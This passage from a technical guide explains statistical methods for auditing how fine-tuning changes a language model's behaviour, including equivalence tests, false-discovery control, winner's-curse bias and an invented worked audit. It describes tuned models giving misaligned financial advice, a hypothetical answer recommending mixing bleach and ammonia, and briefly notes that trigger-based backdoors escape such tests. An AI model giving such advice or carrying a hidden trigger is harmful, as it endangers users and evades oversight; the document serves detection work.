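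With a tolerance of zero, the test would flag almost any fine-tuned model, so the choice of $\epsilon$ matters. Richter and colleagues set it by measuring changes they considered acceptable. Changing Llama 3's sampling settings moved its toxicity scores by a distance of 0.0038. They also fine-tuned the model on five groups of ordinary tasks, such as translation and writing code, and all five made it more toxic. With the tolerance at 0.0038, the test detected all five changes. As they raised the tolerance toward a model's actual distance, the test detected the change less often, as it should.

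In two settings, though, the test flagged a model in 3 of 24 runs when the estimated distance was within the tolerance. If the true false positive rate is 5%, three or more flags in 24 runs would happen about 12% of the time, so this could be chance. The estimated distance could also be slightly too low, which would make the flags correct.

In a second experiment, they set the tolerance to the change in Llama 3's translation scores when the prompt included worked examples. The test compared Llama 3 with Aya 23, a multilingual model, and detected a difference in nearly every run after only 100 samples. The difference was easy to detect because Aya's average score was 0.30 and Llama's was 0.17.

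The test is well suited to checking each new version of a model for a known risk, because it can detect a large change from few answers. It can't find a behavior that nobody has thought to score. Richter and colleagues say it isn't designed for highly isolated changes such as backdoors, where a model misbehaves only when the prompt contains a secret trigger.

### Deciding on each description as it arrives

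DISCO reports its discoveries only at the end, while an online method reports them during the search, without knowing how many hypotheses will follow. Online e-BH does this for e-values by giving each hypothesis a share of the error rate in advance, with shares that add up to at most 1. If the shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, a lone discovery at the 5% level needs an e-value of 40 if it is the first hypothesis and 640 if it is the fifth. Each further discovery lowers these thresholds, so a hypothesis that fails at first can still pass later. The search can continue indefinitely, but a hypothesis tested late needs much stronger evidence. Madras and colleagues see little use for this in an audit, where the budget is finite and the auditor can wait for the results.

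SAFFRON, which Ramdas and colleagues introduced in 2018, is an online method for ordinary p-values that makes a final decision on each hypothesis as soon as its test is done. It sets a threshold $\alpha_j$ for each test before seeing the result and keeps a running estimate of the false discovery rate. In a common version, the estimate is

$$\frac{\sum_{j:\,p_j>0.5} 2\alpha_j}{\max(\text{discoveries so far},\,1)}$$

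and the method chooses its thresholds so that this never exceeds the target. Only tests with a p-value above 0.5 use up the error budget, so an agent that proposes mostly promising descriptions can afford more generous thresholds, and every discovery after the first allows further spending.

SAFFRON suits a search in which a language model writes a description, tests it once on new answers and moves on. Pope and colleagues' procedure works this way when it steers the model away from themes it has already covered. SAFFRON avoids the loss of statistical power from converting p-values to e-values, but its standard guarantee assumes independent p-values, so the tests shouldn't share a batch of base-model answers. It also requires a single p-value for each description, from a sample whose size doesn't depend on the results. If the agent collects more answers because a description looks promising,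 the auditor needs e-values again.

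## Confirming and reporting the differences that remain

Estimates of the differences that pass the auditor's threshold are too large on average, because an overestimate is more likely to pass than an underestimate. This is true whether the auditor corrects for all the tests at the end or decides on each description as it arrives.

Suppose fine-tuning raised the misalignment rate by 2 percentage points and the estimate has a standard error of 1 point. An ordinary 5% test requires an estimate of at least 1.96 points, which about half of all audits would reach. Let $\theta$ be the true shift, $s$ the standard error and $c$ the threshold in standard errors. The estimates that pass have an average of

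$$\theta + s\,\frac{\varphi(c-\theta/s)}{1-\Phi(c-\theta/s)}$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve and $\Phi$ the area to its left. (This ignores the rare significant results in the wrong direction.) With $c=1.96$, the fraction is 0.399/0.516, or 0.77, so the average is about 2.8 points. A Bonferroni correction for 200 tests raises $c$ to 3.66. The fraction becomes 0.1006/0.0485, or about 2.1, and the average rises to 4.1 points, twice the true shift.

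| True shift | Chance of passing at 0.05 | Average estimate that passes | Chance of passing at 0.00025 | Average estimate that passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 17% | 2.5 points | 0.4% | 4.0 points |
| 2 points | 52% | 2.8 points | 4.8% | 4.1 points |
| 4 points | 98% | 4.1 points | 63% | 4.6 points |

Van Zwet and Cator (2020) prove in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* that the exaggeration always grows as power falls and as the threshold gets stricter. When the true shift is 2 points and the estimate has passed the corrected threshold, the usual 95% confidence interval contains the true value only about 48% of the time.

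Estimates that sit only slightly above the lowest value that could pass are one sign of this problem. For the model that had unlearned Harry Potter, Pope and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.588 for the descriptions that passed on BOLD, and the lowest was 0.569. They used the same answers to select the descriptions and to calculate the AUCs, so the true values are probably somewhat lower. For the distilled model on Persona, the average was 0.740 and the lowest 0.593, which leaves much less room for exaggeration.

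The remedy is to draw a fresh sample of answers and report the estimate from that sample. The new answers don't depend on which differences passed the first test, so the error in the new estimate is zero on average.

Without a fresh sample, the auditor can shrink the first estimate. If true shifts are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation $\tau$, van Zwet and Cator's formula multiplies the estimate by $\tau^2/(\tau^2+s^2)$, where $s$ is the estimate's standard error. With $\tau$ and $s$ both at 1 point, an estimate of 4.1 shrinks to about 2. But fine-tuning often changes behavior a lot on a few prompts and not at all on most, which doesn't fit a normal distribution, so shrinkage is better for planning the next sample than for the final report.

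### The confirmation sample

Confirming a claim such as "the tuned model gives misaligned advice about money" requires new prompts, written to test that claim by someone who hasn't seen the earlier answers. Before sampling any new answers, the auditor chooses one test, usually of the average shift per prompt, along with its judge and cutoff. Both models then answer the new prompts under the original settings.

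The sample size should be large enough to detect a smaller effect than the first estimate. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) describes a small trial in which a drug appears to cut risk by 35%, so the researchers plan a second trial with 500 patients. The drug really cuts risk by 8%, which takes roughly 27 times as many patients to detect, so the second trial finds nothing and people conclude that the first result failed to replicate. Such exaggeration is common in medicine. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) gives 13% as the median power of a trial, and at that power a significant result overstates the effect by a factor of 2.9 on average.

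In the invented audit, 20 of the 200 prompts concern money, and the misalignment rate on them rose by 21 points. The auditor plans for a rise of about half that, or 10 points. With five answers per prompt and variances estimated from those 20 prompts, the sample-size formula gives about 100 new prompts for 90% power. Planning for the full 21 points would have given only 23 prompts, which would detect a 10-point rise only about a third of the time.

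High power also reduces bias in the confirmed estimates. If the auditor reports only the differences that pass confirmation, the estimates have a milder form of the same bias and are too large on average by about 12% at 80% power and 6% at 90%. Reporting the failed confirmations too removes this bias.

A fresh sample doesn't remove a judge's bias, so the confirmation stage is a good time for people to read the flagged answers. Few claims remain by then, which keeps the amount of reading manageable.

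### The same prompts or new ones

Repeating a test on the same prompts rules out only chance variation in the models' responses, so new prompts are needed to show that a difference extends to similar questions. *New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, notes that two models can differ significantly in accuracy on a benchmark's questions but not on the wider population of similar questions.

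If a difference persists on the old prompts but disappears on the new ones, the auditor can still report it as a finding about the old prompts.

When Pope and colleagues planted a persona in a model, the average AUC of the validated descriptions fell from 0.94 in their own context to 0.88 in others. For the unlearned model on BOLD, it fell from 0.588 to 0.551, which is close to chance. The earlier overestimate probably accounts for part of the second drop.

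A replication also needs to vary other parts of the experiment that were held fixed. The original experiments in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* reused one set of eight harmful examples, so the results could have depended on those eight. The replication drew ten new, non-overlapping sets for each subject and asked 64 questions with each set. Presenting the examples as demonstrations instead of documents raised the misalignment rate by 30 points for financial examples (95% interval 20 to 41) and by 32 points for sports examples (22 to 42). These intervals come from resampling both the questions and the sets of examples, so they account for chance variation in both.

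### Showing that nothing meaningful changed

A developer often wants to report that fine-tuning did no harm. To support this claim, the auditor has to choose a margin, the largest change that would be unimportant, and show that the true change is smaller. A p-value above 0.05 doesn't support the claim, because a small enough audit will nearly always produce one.

The standard method is two one-sided tests (TOST). One tests whether the auditor can rule out a rise as large as the margin, and the other does the same for a fall. With each test at the 5% level, this amounts to requiring the whole 90% confidence interval to lie inside the margin. Here are two audits with one answer per prompt and a margin of 2 points:

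| | Small audit | Large audit |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers, base model | 10 of 200 | 100 of 2,000 |
| Misaligned answers, tuned model | 11 of 200 | 110 of 2,000 |
| Observed rise | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| p-value for a difference | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| 90% interval | −3.2 to 4.2 points | −0.7 to 1.7 points |
| Inside ±2 points? | No | Yes |

The small audit's data are compatible with a rise of 4 points, so its higher p-value should not be more reassuring. The audit would have detected a real rise from 5% to 7% only about 13% of the time. Its interval would have been too wide to pass even if the two models had produced identical counts.

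If the models really are the same, the number of prompts needed for an 80% chance of passing is

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645+1.28)\,\sigma}{M}\right)^2$$

where $M$ is the margin and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the difference on one prompt. At a 5% misalignment rate and a 2-point margin, this gives about 2,030 prompts with one answer each. A 1-point margin takes four times as many.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) gives tables of such sample sizes for comparing a compressed model with its original. The formula above uses 1.28 because both tests must pass. The tables instead use 0.84, which is correct only if one of the two has to pass. Their true power is therefore 60%, not the stated 80%, and the 2,164 questions given for the benchmark MMLU should be about 3,000.

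In Singh's survey of published results, 69% of 1,398 comparisons of models compressed by volunteers could neither establish equivalence within 2 points nor detect a difference. The share was 78% among 309 comparisons published by a vendor. None of 16 published claims of equivalence had a margin declared in advance.

The equivalence margin has to be chosen independently of the data. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of language model designs by their prediction error. Five pairs were equivalent at a margin of 0.02 and all ten at 0.03, so anyone choosing the margin after seeing the data could have reported either result. Singh at first used the largest difference each source had reported as that source's margin and published a count of four inadequate evaluations, but later withdrew the count because a measured result isn't a margin. With a uniform 2-point margin,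 the count was one out of 11.

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a margin of 5 points because the next tier of models was 30 to 48 points behind, and also reported results at 3 and 7 points. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used a margin of 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, about a fifth of a standard deviation. These reasons make sense for quality scores, but a margin for harmful behavior should depend on how much extra harm is tolerable. With a 2-point margin, a dangerous behavior could go from 0.1% of answers to 2%, becoming twenty times as common, and still count as no meaningful change.

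An average can also stay the same while individual answers change. In 145 of Singh's comparisons, the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. In the most extreme case, 17% of answers went from right to wrong and another 17% from wrong to right. When an auditor samples answers at random, some of these changes are due to chance. If two copies of a model with a 5% misalignment rate each answer every prompt once, they will disagree on 9.5% of prompts, so the baseline is the disagreement rate in the identical-model control.

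### Certain but trivial, rare but serious

A difference can be statistically significant and still lie inside the equivalence margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, found significant differences between the languages for four models. The gaps were at most 4.8 points, and all four models passed an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points.

Suppose the invented audit includes 2,000 everyday prompts with one answer from each model. The base model uses bulleted lists in 600 answers and the tuned model in 840. The p-value is below one in a trillion, but few people will care about the difference. In the same data, three of the tuned model's answers recommend mixing bleach and ammonia to clean a bathroom, which produces a toxic gas, and none of the base model's do. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.25 for this difference.

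Ranking findings by p-value would put the bulleted lists first and drop the three answers with advice that would produce toxic gas. But the 95% interval for the tuned model's rate of such advice runs from 0.03% to 0.44%, so a service that gives a million similar answers a day would give between 300 and 4,400 dangerous ones. The auditor should report the three answers and the interval without claiming that fine-tuning caused them. Showing that it did would take about 5,300 everyday answers from each model if the tuned model's true rate is 0.15%, or far fewer with prompts about cleaning products.

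Each finding needs both models' rates, the difference between them with its confidence interval, and a plain description of how the behavior could harm a user. The severity of that harm has to be judged separately, because statistical tests don't measure it.

### The invented audit from start to finish

In the full invented audit, fine-tuning raised the misalignment rate from 5% to 55% on eight of the 20 money questions in the bank, but the auditor doesn't know this. The auditor fixes the plan, including a 2-point margin for misalignment on other subjects, before drawing any answers.

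| Stage | Prompts | New answers, both models together | Tested | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen every prompt for a gap of three or more | 200 | 4,000 | 200 prompts | 9 |
| Identical-model control | The same 200 | 2,000 | 200 prompts | 2, both false |
| Retest the flagged prompts | 9 of the 200 | 1,800 | 9 prompts | 7 |
| Test a language model's descriptions | 400 new | 800 | 10 descriptions | 2 |
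| Confirm the claim about money | 100 new | 1,000 | 1 claim | 1 |
| Confirm the two descriptions | 2,000 new | 4,000 | 2 claims | 1 |
| Test for equivalence outside money | The same 2,000 | None | 1 claim | 1 |

The control flags two prompts, so about two of the nine flagged in the real comparison are probably flukes. The retest draws 100 new answers per prompt from each model and uses Holm's correction for nine tests. Two prompts that had 30-point gaps in the screen have almost no gap in the retest. The other seven all concern money, and their rate rises by 49 points on average.

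A language model reads 20 answers from each model and writes ten descriptions of how they differ, which the auditor screens at a false discovery rate of 10%. Two pass: the tuned model uses more bulleted lists, and it asks fewer follow-up questions. Including the claim about money, the auditor now has three claims to confirm and uses Holm's correction for three tests.

People read every answer the judge flagged on the 100 new money questions. They confirm 26 misaligned answers out of 500 for the base model and 116 out of 500 for the tuned model, a rise of 18 percentage points. An estimate from the seven retested prompts would have been 49 points, because the screen had selected the questions with the largest changes.

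The increase in bulleted lists is confirmed at 12 points. The drop in follow-up questions shrinks from 5.5 points to 1.0, and the 95% interval for the change is −3.0 to 1.0, so the auditor reports it as unconfirmed. On the 2,000 everyday prompts, none of them about money, the misalignment rate is 4.9% for the base model and 5.3% for the tuned model. The 90% interval for the change is −0.7 to 1.5 points, which is inside the margin.

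The final statement could read:

On 100 new questions about money, the tuned model gave misaligned answers 23.2% of the time and the base model 5.2%, a rise of 18 points (95% interval 12 to 24). On 2,000 everyday prompts about other subjects, the average rate of misaligned answers changed by less than the 2-point margin set in advance. Three of the tuned model's everyday answers, and none of the base model's, recommended mixing bleach and ammonia. Three answers are too few to attribute to fine-tuning, but they are serious enough to investigate before release. The tuned model also uses bulleted lists more often (42% against 30%). These results describe one tuned model and may not hold for others trained on the same data.

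### What the report must state

*evalci* can print a comparison as one line with the difference, its interval, the p-value and the sample size. That is enough for a single planned test, but if there were several tests, readers also need to know how many. When *evalci*'s author reanalyzed a ranking of nine models, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not significant after correction for all 36 possible pairs.

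The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), written by a group of government institutes, tells evaluators to grade all models by the same criteria, check automated scores against human judgments, and document each change they make while refining a protocol. It does not cover interpreting results or testing how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and a behavioral diff needs both.

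Singh recommends publishing the result for every question so that others can recheck the claim. The scoring code matters as much, because in one of Singh's tests, changing the rule that extracts the final answer from a model's text raised the model's measured accuracy on math problems from 23% to 57% with no change in the text. Domingues and colleagues separately report the answers that their judge could not score reliably.

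| Item | What to state | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | Model versions, temperature, top-p, system prompt, chat template, length limit, servers, dates | A control with one batch from each server finds more differences than label shuffling predicts |
| Prompts | Source, number, subject groups, and which prompts suggested each claim | The difference repeats on old prompts and vanishes on new ones |
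| Samples | Answers per prompt, and how many were refused, incoherent or dropped | The two models have very different numbers of scored answers |
| Judge | Version, exact instructions, cutoff, blinding, agreement with people on each model's answers | The base model gets more flags when told to copy the tuned model's length and format |
| Number of tests | Every prompt, description, cutoff and checkpoint tried, including failures | The report gives an unusual cutoff without a reason, or p-values bunch just below 0.05 |
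| Correction | Method, error rate, and which tests form each family | Regrouping the tests changes the main finding |
| Control result | Differences found between identical models | The real comparison finds about as many |
| Estimates and intervals | The confirmation estimate with the first one beside it, and the number of independent prompts | The first estimate barely passed and the second is much smaller, or the interval treats repeated answers as separate prompts |
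| Claims of no change | The margin, the reason for it and when the auditor fixed it | The only evidence is a p-value above 0.05, or the margin is barely wider than the interval |
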